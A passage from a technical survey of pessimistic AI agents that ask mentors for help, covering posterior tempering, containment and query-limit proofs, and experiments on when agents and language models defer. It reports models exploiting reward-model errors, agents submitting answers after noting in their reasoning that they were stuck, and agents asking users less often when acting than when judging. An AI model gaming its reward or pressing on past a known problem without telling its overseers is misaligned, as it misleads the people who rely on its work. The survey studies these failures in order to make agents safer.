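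The inequality holds because raising numbers below one to a power above one makes them smaller, so the denominator is at most one. The imitator keeps any model with weight of at least α, so it can lose the true policy only if that policy's exact weight falls below $\alpha^T$. The martingale argument bounds the probability of this by $\alpha^T/w$. With $\alpha=10^{-6}$ and $w=0.5$, the bound is two in a million at $T=1$ and about 0.5 at $T=0.1$. To restore the original bound at $T=0.1$, the designer would have to lower α to $10^{-60}$.

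The delivery robot example shows that the danger is real and not an artifact of a loose bound. The true demonstrator model gives the ramp probability 0.7, and an equally weighted rival gives it 0.4. There is a 9% chance that the demonstrator takes the stairs on the first two queries, which would make the rival four times as probable as the true model. At $T=1$, both models stay in the top set. At $T=0.1$, the relative weight of the true model is $4^{-10}$, just under one in a million, so the robot drops it, keeps only the rival, and never queries again. From then on, the robot takes the stairs 60% of the time, twice as often as its demonstrator.

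The query guarantee gets no worse under full cooling. The models keep their ranking, and a model stays in the top set only if

$$\sum_{\nu'\text{ ranked at or above }\nu}\left(\frac{p(\nu')}{p(\nu)}\right)^{1/T} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Every ratio in the sum is at least one, so cooling can only increase the sum. The cold top set is therefore a subset of the ordinary one with the same α, and its members disagree no more than the ordinary set's members do on any given history. At the travel agency, where the imitator took about 140 orders per client to discard a typical wrong model, a temperature of 0.1 would cut this to about 14. But the upper bound on the probability of discarding the true model would exceed one, so it would guarantee nothing.

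### Rare variants and memorized histories

Full cooling is even worse for the reward-seeking agent. Only the prior separates the zero-reward variant from the true environment, and full cooling raises their ratio $c_E$ to the power $1/T$. At $T=0.1$, this turns a ratio of 0.001 into $10^{-30}$. The chance of causing the event $E$ for the first time is then at most $(1-\beta)^T/(c_E w)$. In the earlier example with $w=0.01$, setting $1-\beta$ to $10^{-7}$ kept this bound at 1%. At $T=0.1$, the same bound would require $1-\beta$ to be $10^{-70}$. If the agent keeps its original $\beta$, its top set excludes the variant once the true environment has nearly all the weight, and its calculation then gives it no reason to avoid the event.

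Likelihood cooling leaves the prior unchanged, so the variant keeps a thousandth of the true model's weight. But the true model is at greater risk of losing its own weight. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between the ramp and the stairs by a fair coin, and the prior halves with each extra bit of a model's description. After $n$ choices, the true model assigns the record a probability of $2^{-n}$. A model that contains the record assigns it a probability of 1, but needs about $n$ more bits, so its prior weight is lower by a factor of about $2^{-n}$. With exact weights, the two effects roughly cancel. At $T=1/2$, the true model's likelihood becomes $2^{-2n}$, and the model containing the record gains a factor of two over the true model with every choice. After about 20 choices, the true model has less than a millionth of the other model's weight.

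In this example the imitator asks every time rather than becoming reckless, because two memorized records, one continuing with the ramp and the other with the stairs, fit equally well and contradict each other. The demonstrator's answers never end the queries, since longer records always replace the ones an answer eliminates. Both containment and limited querying have failed. Likelihood cooling and full cooling are the same if all the prior weights are equal, as at the travel agency.

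Warming the likelihood is safe. For any wrong model $\nu$ and true model $\mu$, the update multiplies the relative weight of $\nu$ by a power of the ratio of their forecasts, and on average this factor satisfies

$$\sum_x \mu(x\mid D)\left(\frac{\nu(x\mid D)}{\mu(x\mid D)}\right)^{1/T}\le 1 \qquad\text{when } T\ge 1$$

For the token machine with a true chance of 0.5 and a rival that says 0.9, each pull multiplies the rival's weight relative to the truth by an average of 1.64 at $T=0.5$, exactly 1 at $T=1$, and 0.89 at $T=2$. When $T \geq 1$, the inverse weight of the truth is a supermartingale, meaning its average never rises. The inequality behind containment therefore still applies, and the chance of ever losing the truth is at most $\alpha/w$, as with exact weights.

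Warming only the likelihood requires more queries. At $T=2$, the imitator at the travel agency would need about 280 orders per client to discard a wrong model, instead of 140. The number of queries still levels off, because while the truth's exact weight exceeds $s$, every model in the warm top set has an exact weight of at least $\alpha^T w^{T-1}s$, and the original proof applies with this bound in place of $\alpha$. Warming the whole posterior has no such guarantee, because it also flattens the prior, and on an infinite list of models the flattened weights may not have a finite sum.

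### Colder agents that earned more reward

Games offer a direct test of temperature in agents that act on their uncertainty. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studied deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action. The agent kept ten chains of posterior samples and explored by Thompson sampling, using each sampled network for several steps. The study used no data augmentation.

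Agents with colder posteriors earned more reward on four simplified Atari games, with 50 runs at each temperature. This held even on Breakout, where the team had tuned the other settings for $T=1$. It also held on Deep Sea, a task designed to reward exploration, where one would expect overconfidence to do the most harm. The best results often came at $T=0$, where each chain searches for the most probable network and the agent is effectively a deep ensemble.

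Van der Vaart and colleagues traced part of the effect to the prior. A heavier-tailed prior improved the agent at $T=1$ with almost no extra computation. A prior fitted to networks trained on other tasks nearly closed the gap between $T=1$ and $T=0$ on three of the games and barely changed the results at $T=0$. They also rejected the usual likelihood, which assumes normally distributed prediction errors, in all 19 environments. When they fitted a likelihood to the actual errors of a trained agent, $T=1$ beat $T=0$ on most games, but both agents earned much less than with the usual likelihood, and on one game neither learned anything.

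An engineer who tuned a pessimistic agent for reward would probably choose the coldest setting. In these games that is sensible, because after a fatal mistake the agent just starts a new episode. The agents had no mentor, and reward measured how well they played on average. In containment, the risk is a single action that cannot be undone, and as $T$ approaches zero the limit $\alpha^T/w$ rises toward $1/w$, which is useless as a limit.

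### Wrong models or faulty inference

The implications of a cold-posterior effect for the query theorems depend on its cause. If the models are wrong, realizability already fails at $T=1$. The truth has zero prior weight, so $\alpha/w$ is infinite at every temperature. A more accurate approximation to the posterior would bring the agent closer to a distribution that carries no guarantee. Kapoor and colleagues recall Wilson and Izmailov's argument that every realistic model is somewhat wrong, so it would be surprising if $T=1$ were generally best.

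If the models are right and the inference is faulty, the exact posterior would still protect the agent, but the effect shows that the agent isn't using it. The proper fix is then better inference. Cooling only adjusts the posterior's overall width, which helps with familiar inputs but, as with the two sensors, can hide the agent's ignorance about unfamiliar ones.

The cold-posterior effect can come from a wrong model or from inaccurate inference. For the image classifiers, the evidence suggests a wrong model, because the effect disappeared when Izmailov and colleagues switched off data augmentation and kept the original sampler. The Q-learning results also suggest a wrong model, since better priors reduced the effect without any change to the sampler. Mean-field approximations, however, can produce the effect even when the model is correct. Kim and colleagues also give a reason to suspect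 samplers, which often produce samples that lack variety.

Developers can partly tell whether the cold-posterior effect comes from the inference or from the model and prior by repeating a check that Wenzel and colleagues made on small networks. They would draw a network from the prior, use it to label artificial data, and fit the posterior to those data. The model and prior are then correct by construction, so if lower temperatures still give better predictions on average over many such draws, the inference is causing the effect. If the effect appears only with real data, the model or the prior is the more likely cause.

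### Warmer posteriors for wrong models

Statisticians had studied tempering long before the cold-posterior effect was reported, and mostly recommended warming rather than cooling. Peter Grünwald showed that Bayesian updating can go badly wrong when none of the candidate models is right, and proposed SafeBayes, which uses the data to choose how much to warm the likelihood. McLatchie and colleagues agree that warming can help in small and moderate samples. Warming helps when the likelihood treats the data as stronger evidence than they are, which makes the posterior too narrow, whereas cooling helps when the likelihood assumes more noise than the data contain, which makes the posterior too wide.

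Suppose the robot's demonstrator takes the ramp with probability 0.7 and the stairs with probability 0.3, but the only models on the list assign the ramp probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, with equal prior weights. While both models are in the top set, the robot takes each route with the lower of the two probabilities they assign it, which is 0.5 for the ramp and 0.1 for the stairs, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.4. Although neither model is true, the robot is as safe as containment would have made it, because it is less likely than the demonstrator to take either route.

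The 50% model fits slightly better, by an average of 0.07 nats per answer. With $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the robot discards the other model after a typical number of answers that depends on the temperature of the likelihood:

| Temperature | Answers before the robot stops asking |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 1 | 190 |
| 10 | 1,900 |

Afterwards the agent takes the stairs half the time, well above the demonstrator's 30%, and never asks again. A fixed warm temperature only delays this. With a richer list of models, the delay might give developers time to notice that none of them fits well.

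Choosing the temperature from data can produce either extreme. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) compared five ways to choose the power $1/T$ in simulated linear regressions with up to 5,000 observations. The power chosen by SafeBayes settled near a constant. Bayesian cross-validation scores forecasts of each observation from all the others. When the model lacked a relevant variable, this method chose a power that shrank roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. With such a power, the total evidence against the robot's 90% model would stay bounded however many answers arrived, so the robot would keep both models and ask with probability 0.4 forever.

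Ray and colleagues report that Bayesian cross-validation and splitting the data into training and test sets also have a fixed chance of choosing an infinite power. The posterior then collapses to the single best-fitting model, and an imitator with that posterior would never ask. A developer who tuned the temperature for predictive performance could arrive at this posterior by correctly following a standard procedure.

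## Experiments with neural agents that ask for help

Bengio and colleagues tested pessimistic decisions with an exact posterior, which gives a baseline for judging neural agents. Their task is a bandit with ten arms that can explode. Each episode begins with a hidden string of ten random bits and a random string for each arm, and the agent can see the arms' strings. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its string and the hidden string both have a 1, and each reward is that average plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden strings, updates the weights exactly after every reward, and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.

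If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps. The threshold is the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, about 4.1, so the most rewarding arms are also the most likely to make the bandit explode.

Before the agent chooses an arm, a guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit $C$. The agent has no mentor, so the episode ends if the guardrail forbids every arm. Bengio and colleagues compared four ways to estimate this chance, each over 10,000 episodes.

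| Source of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The true model | Almost no explosions when C is small, many at C = 0.1 |
| The Bayes mixture | No explosions when C is small, many when it is larger |
| The worst case in the imitator's top set | Many explosions when α is near 1; almost every arm forbidden, and little reward, when α is near 0 |
| The model with the highest product of posterior weight and explosion chance | About as cautious as the top set with a small α |

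At intermediate values of α, the top set did about as well as the mixture, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. So even with exact weights, pessimism over a small top set had no consistent advantage over averaging.

The true model does poorly at $C=0.1$ because the risk accumulates over the episode. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the risk for the whole episode below 1%, an agent that knew the true model would need a limit of about 0.0004 per step.

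Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the top set's worst-case estimate was too high, using an agent that chose arms at random and could not explode. The theorem guarantees that this estimate is at least the true chance of an explosion with probability $1-\alpha/w$. Here $w=1/1024$, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger α, overestimates were on average much more common than the guarantee required, but they came from the safer arms. When an arm's true chance of an explosion was 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

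They leave the effect of approximation error as an open problem. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. They also expect the top set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior.

### Imitators built on ensembles

No published experiment appears to combine Cohen and Hutter's query rule, or the imitator's, with an approximate posterior over neural networks. The travel agency experiment tested the imitator's rule with exact posterior weights, and the exploding bandit has no queries. The closest neural systems come from robotics, where researchers had combined imitation with requests for help before either pessimistic agent existed.

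Many of these systems build on DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator labels the situations that the learner itself reaches. Cohen and colleagues review several of them. Zhang and Cho's 2017 system predicts the learner's error and asks for help when the predicted error exceeds a threshold. A later version by Hoque and others keeps asking until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold, so it interrupts the demonstrator less often but for longer.

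Menda and others' EnsembleDAgger (2019) is closer to the pessimistic imitator. It trains several networks to imitate the demonstrator and hands control to the demonstrator when the networks disagree too much or, during training, when the imitator's action is too far from the demonstrator's. The second check requires the demonstrator's action, so EnsembleDAgger queries the demonstrator much more than the other systems do. In simulations of a pendulum and a running robot, it was safer than earlier versions of DAgger.

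ThriftyDAgger (2021), also by Hoque and others, asks for help when the members of an ensemble disagree or when a separate network predicts that the robot is unlikely to complete its task. The designer chooses in advance how often the robot may ask. With help available during execution, the robot succeeded every time at a simulated task and at a physical one, routing a cable around obstacles.

These results show that ensemble disagreement can be a useful reason to ask for help. But a fixed budget limits the query rate in advance, whereas in the limited-querying guarantee the rate follows from how much the plausible models disagree. If a robot with a 5% budget enters a situation where every action is doubtful, it must either exceed the budget or act without help.

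### Asking at the far wall

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines when an agent asks a mentor for help, as well as how often. The agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far right in training but can be anywhere in the test, where the agent often jumps over it and runs on to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The mentor is a second agent trained with coins in random places.

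The agent asked for help when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. Trinh and colleagues compared five such signals on 1,000 test levels, with thresholds taken from the training levels. Help improved the results at every query rate, and the five signals did about equally well. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only feature that differed from training.

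An agent that asked for help just as often, but at random moments, collected significantly more coins. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random queries brought help earlier, before the agent had gone wrong.

How often the agent asked for help is another sign that it did not detect the change. A threshold that would make it ask on 20% of training steps also made it ask on very nearly 20% of test steps, so its overall uncertainty had hardly risen even though it was now failing at the task.

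Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, a separate network that scores how unusual an input is. It did no better than random queries. To find out why, they trained two query policies directly on the test levels, which a developer could not normally do. Both did far better than every other method, but they asked at different times:

| What the query policy could see | Queries with a coin in view | Queries with no coin in view |
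|---|---|---|
| The game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The playing agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that used the internal features asked for help near ledges instead of near coins. The playing agent's features probably do not represent the coin, because running to the right had always been enough. If so, a posterior over only the last layer of this network would miss the coin too, as in the earlier example of the icy ramp.

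### Nineteen changed environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The agents had mastered one set of tasks and then faced a changed set, with an expert available for the first time. The paper compared 23 methods by a score that subtracts a penalty for each query from the reward, averaged over several penalty sizes. The score therefore does not show query rates and failure rates separately.

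No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. In several of them, asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more elaborate methods. The tuning did not use the expert, and the only information it used from the new tasks was the agent's average score when working alone. Danesh and colleagues used that score to decide how far to undertrain a copy of the agent, then let the copy ask the fully trained agent for help on the old tasks. In most environments, the settings they chose this way were nearly as good as those they would have chosen by testing under the real conditions.

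Query policies trained directly on the new tasks did much better than those based on simple signals in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 of the 19, the trained policies did better with access to the raw observations than with only the agent's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues conclude that training an agent to act alone does not give it uncertainty information that is easy to extract and useful for deciding when to ask for help.

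Both studies used signals from a single network or an anomaly detector, and neither tested disagreement within an ensemble, so they are weak evidence about ensembles. They do show that query rules need to be compared with asking at random, because a rule may beat "never ask" due to the mentor's skill rather than the timing of its queries.

High uncertainty is also not quite the right condition for asking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews a better rule, under which the agent defers when

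$$\text{its own expected loss} > \text{the expert's expected loss} + \text{the cost of a query}$$

Cohen and Hutter's condition $X > Y + Z$ has the same form, with the mentor's value in place of the expert's loss and a random number in place of the cost. An agent may be very uncertain in a situation where the mentor could do no better, so querying there gains nothing.

### Language models that hand over decisions

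In several recent systems, a large language model acts as a mentor to a smaller one. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks described in text. When the small model assigns a low average probability to the words of its chosen action, it hands that step to the large model. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold to produce about five queries per task, which came to roughly 15% of all steps.

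| Who decides | Tasks completed within 50 steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with queries to GPT-5.2 when uncertain | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-80B, with queries to GPT-5.2 at random | 77.0% |

The advantage over random queries is 3.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so the result for this pair of models alone is weak evidence. The best uncertainty signal also beat random queries for the other pairs that Piatrashyn and colleagues tested.

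Queries came mostly late in a task, because the small model grew more uncertain as it went further down a wrong path. In a maze game, they clustered soon after an unfavorable start and again late in the game. The uncertainty score was moderately informative. On 2,411 steps that another model had labeled right or wrong, it ranked a wrong step above a right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

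Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the decision as a Bayesian one. While the small model writes an answer, a separate calculation updates the probability that the answer will be correct. If a stronger model is right 90% of the time, a query costs 0.15 and a wrong answer costs 1, then at the end of the answer the small model should ask whenever this probability is below $0.9-0.15=0.75$. Shaikh also proved a limit on what errors in the probability estimate can cost, which grows in proportion to the average error. If $B$ is the exact probability, $\hat B$ the estimate and $L$ the cost of a wrong answer, then at the threshold where asking and finishing alone cost the same, the extra expected cost is at most

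$$L\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|B-\hat B|\,\big]$$

A small average error is reassuring if every mistake does little harm. But if one mistake does as much harm as a million ordinary ones, an average error of 0.001 allows extra harm equal to that of 1,000 ordinary mistakes.

Shaikh then simulated confident errors by giving some wrong answers the same signals as correct ones. When 30% of the wrong answers looked correct, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the query rate fell from 47% to 37%. The error rate tripled, but to a developer who monitored only the queries, the agent would have seemed to need less help. In a trial with real coding models, the estimate became better at telling success from failure as the model wrote more of its answer. Waiting therefore helps an agent decide whether to ask. This is useful when the agent is writing an answer, but waiting is dangerous if an earlier step cannot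 be undone.

### Noticing a gap without asking about it

Other benchmarks test whether language models ask people for missing information. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Models could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about those details. The table gives the results for database tasks, with three attempts at each.

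| Model | Solved with all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. A model that finds most gaps on average can still fail often. With 3.8 gaps, the average per task, a model that finds each gap with probability 0.61, independently of the others, would find all of them in only about 15% of attempts.

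Most gaps became visible only after the model had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11% without it. The GPT models usually failed to notice that anything was missing, whereas in 45% of one class of failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) similarly found that coding agents often kept going after gathering enough evidence to see that they could not remove an obstacle. A tool for calling a human reduced the problem, but in three of the models that responded to it, 12% to 26% of such runs still continued to the step limit.

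In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had ten models judge whether an agent should carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a file, or ask the user first. The models then worked on the same 48 scenarios themselves, using simulated tools. Every model chose to ask less often when acting than when judging. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Pochampally also tested three models on decisions determined by an explicit written rule, and they followed it with at least 97% accuracy.

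Errors also occur in the other direction, as the title of *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports.

These failures to act on a recognized problem would not affect a pessimistic agent in the same way. It calculates a probability of asking and follows it, so an agent that computed a probability of 1 would always ask. But the calculation depends on the agent's models. If no plausible model represents the missing detail, the models agree and the agent does not ask, as with the GPT models and the CoinRun player. Training can make a model somewhat better at noticing what is missing. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions and for finding more of the gaps, and penalized it for irrelevant questions. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and practice on database tasks also helped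 with programming. The reward depended on the researchers knowing where the model should have asked, which they did because they had planted the gaps.

### The lowest score from several reward models

Experiments with reward models are closer to the way pessimistic agents use a minimum. A reward model is a network that learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers. If developers optimize the answers too hard for this score, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and others trained five reward models and used the lowest of their scores. They measured real quality with a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgment.

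When a language model wrote many answers and the ensemble picked the best one, taking the minimum score over its few networks almost eliminated the decline. When the language model was trained on the score by reinforcement learning, taking the minimum always reduced the decline, and combining it with a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the decline.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and others, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In the usual kind, the members start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. In the other kind, the members are also pretrained separately. Separate pretraining worked better, and both kinds beat a single reward model. But the language model could still exploit both kinds, because their members made similar mistakes. For instance, they overvalued answers written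 as lists, so the language model learned to write more lists.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose an answer has true quality $r$, all members share an error $s$, and member $i$ also has its own error $e_i$. The lowest score is then

$$\min_i\,(r+s+e_i) = r+s+\min_i e_i$$

Taking the minimum protects against a single member that scores an answer too high, but it does not reduce the error that all members share. Suppose that $r$ and $s$ are independent and vary equally between answers, and ignore the individual errors. If a developer picks the best-scoring of 1,000 answers, on average half of that answer's apparent advantage is shared error, however many members the ensemble has.

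An imitator or a reward-seeking agent built on networks with a common pretrained base would have the same weakness. The weakness would be worse in the reward-seeking agent, because it searches for the plan with the highest worst-case value. Plans that every network overvalues will tend to win this search, and the networks' agreement will make those plans look safe. This is one form of the exploitation that Bengio and colleagues feared. In the exact theory, it cannot happen while the true model is in the top set, because the true model does not share the error.

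### Average rates and single lifetimes

Nearly all of these experiments measure average performance in environments that restart. Cohen and colleagues noted this limitation in the imitation experiments, and Danesh and colleagues acknowledge it in their own. Suppose an agent makes an irreversible mistake in 1% of episodes. With restarts, it succeeds 99% of the time. Over a single life as long as 1,000 episodes, its chance of avoiding every such mistake is 0.004%. Restarts also make late queries look better than they are, because an agent that asks after a mistake loses at most the current episode.

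The number of trials limits what any such test can establish. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per episode, at 95% confidence. Cohen and colleagues saw no client quit in their 20 runs at the travel agency, which by itself shows only that the risk is below about 14% per run. Their theorem puts the chance of a containment failure at no more than $5\times10^{-9}$. To support that figure by testing alone, they would need about 600 million runs without a failure.

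Most of the recent experiments cannot test the limited-querying guarantee. In CoinRun, the 19 changed environments and ALFWorld, the agents did not update their parameters after the mentor's answers. Their query rates depended on a fixed threshold or probability, so the rates would not be expected to fall toward zero with experience. The systems based on DAgger do learn from the answers, but a decline in the demonstrator's workload is not evidence of containment, because overconfidence can also cause it.

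A small problem with a known exact posterior would allow a more direct test. At the travel agency, a developer could train an approximate posterior on the same orders and, after each query, divide the weight it gives the employee's true policy by the exact weight. The lowest ratio in a run is the largest $c$ for which $q(\pi^d)\ge c\,p(\pi^d)$ held throughout, and the bound on losing the true policy depends directly on $c$. This would measure the loss of weight without waiting for a rare disaster. A result on half a million models would not necessarily transfer to a large network, but a very small $c$ even in the small problem would be strong evidence against the approximation.

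## Bounds that do not need an exact posterior

Nobody can yet measure how far a large network's approximate posterior is from the exact one. Some guarantees about asking for help avoid this problem because their proofs don't use a posterior. They rely on other assumptions, and they preserve different parts of the exact theory's guarantees.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, replaced disagreement between models with distance. They describe each situation by $n$ numbers, so situations are points in space. At each step, their agent does the following:

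1. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action.
2. The agent looks in its memory for the nearest situation in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that situation is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks, does what the mentor says and adds the new situation to its memory.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the predicted action. It also asks at random now and then, to give the learning algorithm more examples.

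The agent therefore never takes an action alone unless the mentor has taken it in a similar situation. This is safe only if knowledge transfers between similar situations, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

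Copying what the mentor did in $s'$ raises the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between $s'$ and the current state, so each wrong prediction that the agent acts on adds at most $L\varepsilon$. If $L=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 50 mistakes add at most 5 percentage points in total. The learning algorithm could be a neural network with no posterior, since the only property of the algorithm that affects this limit is how many mistakes it makes.

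A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more queries, because the number of stored situations needed to cover the space grows like $\varepsilon^{-n}$. Plaut and colleagues chose $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ for a run of $T$ steps. Up to constant factors, they proved these limits:

$$\text{added risk of catastrophe: } L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

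$$\text{number of queries: } T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}+D^n\right)$$

Here $D$ is the width of the region that the agent visits, and $d$ measures how rich the class of possible mentor policies is. $\sigma$ is close to zero if the situations the agent faces can be concentrated on a few troublesome ones. The mentor's policy must be deterministic and belong to a known class. This is still a form of realizability, but the bound does not depend on a prior weight.

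Both halves of the query guarantee have a counterpart here. As runs get longer, the total added risk and the share of steps with a query both tend to zero. The agent also loses little reward compared with a mentor who starts in the same place on a separate run. Plaut and colleagues point out that earlier reward guarantees for agents with mentors, including Cohen and Hutter's, compare agent and mentor only from situations the agent has already reached. An agent could satisfy such a guarantee even after a mistake had left it in a situation where every action yields little reward.

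These bounds are weakest in their rates: ignoring other factors, the added risk and the share of steps with a query both shrink only like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$.

| Numbers describing a situation | This factor after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 0.10 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 0.53 | $10^{44}$ |
| 4,096 | 0.998 | $10^{16{,}388}$ |

The last row has the size of a typical hidden layer in a language model. If the situations that arise lie near a low-dimensional surface, covering them takes far fewer queries, but the theorem does not use this structure.

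A neural agent does not need to know $L$, only how far away the nearest relevant memory is. A hidden layer is the obvious place to measure that distance, provided local generalization holds there. If an icy ramp and a dry ramp produce the same hidden activity, and the mentor takes only the dry one because the icy one is dangerous, the distance is zero and no finite $L$ satisfies the inequality. The CoinRun player probably had this problem, since its features seemed not to represent the coin. Distances between raw images can instead be too large, because a change in lighting can separate two pictures of the same ramp and prompt a needless query.

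Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good encoding has to place the two spots far apart. They compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. They note that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the class of mentor policies is simple and the situations are well spread.

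### Rejecting models by likelihood ratio

The inequality behind containment needs a fair game, but not Bayes' rule. Let $r$ be any forecaster of the demonstrator's choices, such as a neural network, that fixes its probabilities before seeing each choice. For every candidate policy $\pi$, multiply these ratios over all the demonstrator's answers $a_i$ so far:

$$E_t(\pi)=\prod_{i}\frac{r(a_i)}{\pi(a_i)}$$

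If $\pi$ is the true policy, the next ratio has an expected value of at most one, because $\pi$ cancels as it did in the containment proof:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{r(a)}{\pi(a)}\le\sum_a r(a)=1$$

The chance that $E_t(\pi^d)$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. Statisticians call the value of such a product an e-value, and the sets of models not yet rejected form a confidence sequence:

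$$C_t=\{\pi: E_t(\pi)<1/\delta\},\qquad P\left(\pi^d\in C_t\text{ for all }t\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

An imitator could use $C_t$ as its top set. Containment would then hold without a posterior or prior weight, so it would also hold for continuous parameters, where $w=0$ made the earlier bound infinite. A poor forecaster would reject fewer wrong models, but containment would still hold.

Exact inference is the special case in which $r$ is the Bayes mixture. $E_t(\pi)$ is then the prior weight of $\pi$ divided by its posterior weight, so $C_t$ contains every model that has kept more than a fraction $\delta$ of its prior weight. In the exploding-bandit paper, Bengio and colleagues state the containment result in this form and show that the bound is tight.

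The limit on queries is harder to keep. If the list of models is finite and $r$ is the mixture, every model in $C_t$ has a posterior weight above $\delta$ times the smallest prior weight, and the original proof applies with that product in place of $\alpha$. This argument fails for an infinite list, which has no smallest prior weight. An infinite list can also include models that have memorized the demonstrator's record, as in the earlier coin-flip example. No forecaster can reject these models, so the imitator queries the demonstrator every time.

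A designer could prevent this by giving complex models a larger $\delta$, which makes them easier to reject. With $\delta=\alpha/w(\pi)$ and the mixture as forecaster, a model stays on the list if its posterior weight exceeds $\alpha$, and the chance of rejecting the true model is again $\alpha/w$. Containment does not require a prior, but limiting queries this way on a rich list of models reintroduces one.

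The reward-seeking agent shows the same trade-off. A likelihood test cannot reject a zero-reward variant before the variant's event happens without also rejecting the true environment. The ratio $c_E$ drops out of the bound, and the agent respects precedent for every event that has a variant on the list. But almost any action makes something happen for the first time, such as "the robot takes the ramp on a Tuesday after rain". If the list includes variants for such events, every plan has a worst-case value of zero and the agent always asks. In Cohen and Hutter's theory, the prior lets the agent ignore these contrived events.

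One advantage of likelihood tests over posteriors is that $C_t$ can become empty, which is strong evidence that the true model was never on the list. Posterior weights always add up to one, so some model always appears plausible. In the earlier example, the demonstrator chooses the ramp 70% of the time, and suppose only a 50% model and a 90% model are available. With $\delta=0.01$, a forecaster that knew the true rate would typically reject the 90% model after about 30 answers and the 50% model after about 56. But once only the 50% model is left, there is no disagreement between models to trigger a query, so the robot stops asking and gets the other 26 answers only if queries are forced.

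### Searching the set with a network

To act on $C_t$, an imitator built on networks must find the lowest probability that any qualifying network gives to each action $a$:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \pi_\phi(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}(\phi)<\text{loss}(r)+\log(1/\delta)$$

The loss is the total log loss on the demonstrator's answers. Checking whether a given network qualifies takes one pass through the record and doesn't require computing the posterior's normalizing constant. Kosoy's proposal to deliberately train a dissenting network can use this loss to measure how plausible that network is.

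Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the minimum. It might stop at a network that gives the stairs probability 0.3 when another qualifying network gives them 0.01. An incomplete search can only overstate the minimum, so its errors always make the imitator less cautious. A perfect search over large networks would make the imitator too cautious, because it would nearly always find a network that gives a low probability, and the imitator would keep asking. In practice, the imitator's caution might depend on how thorough the search was, which is not evidence about the demonstrator.

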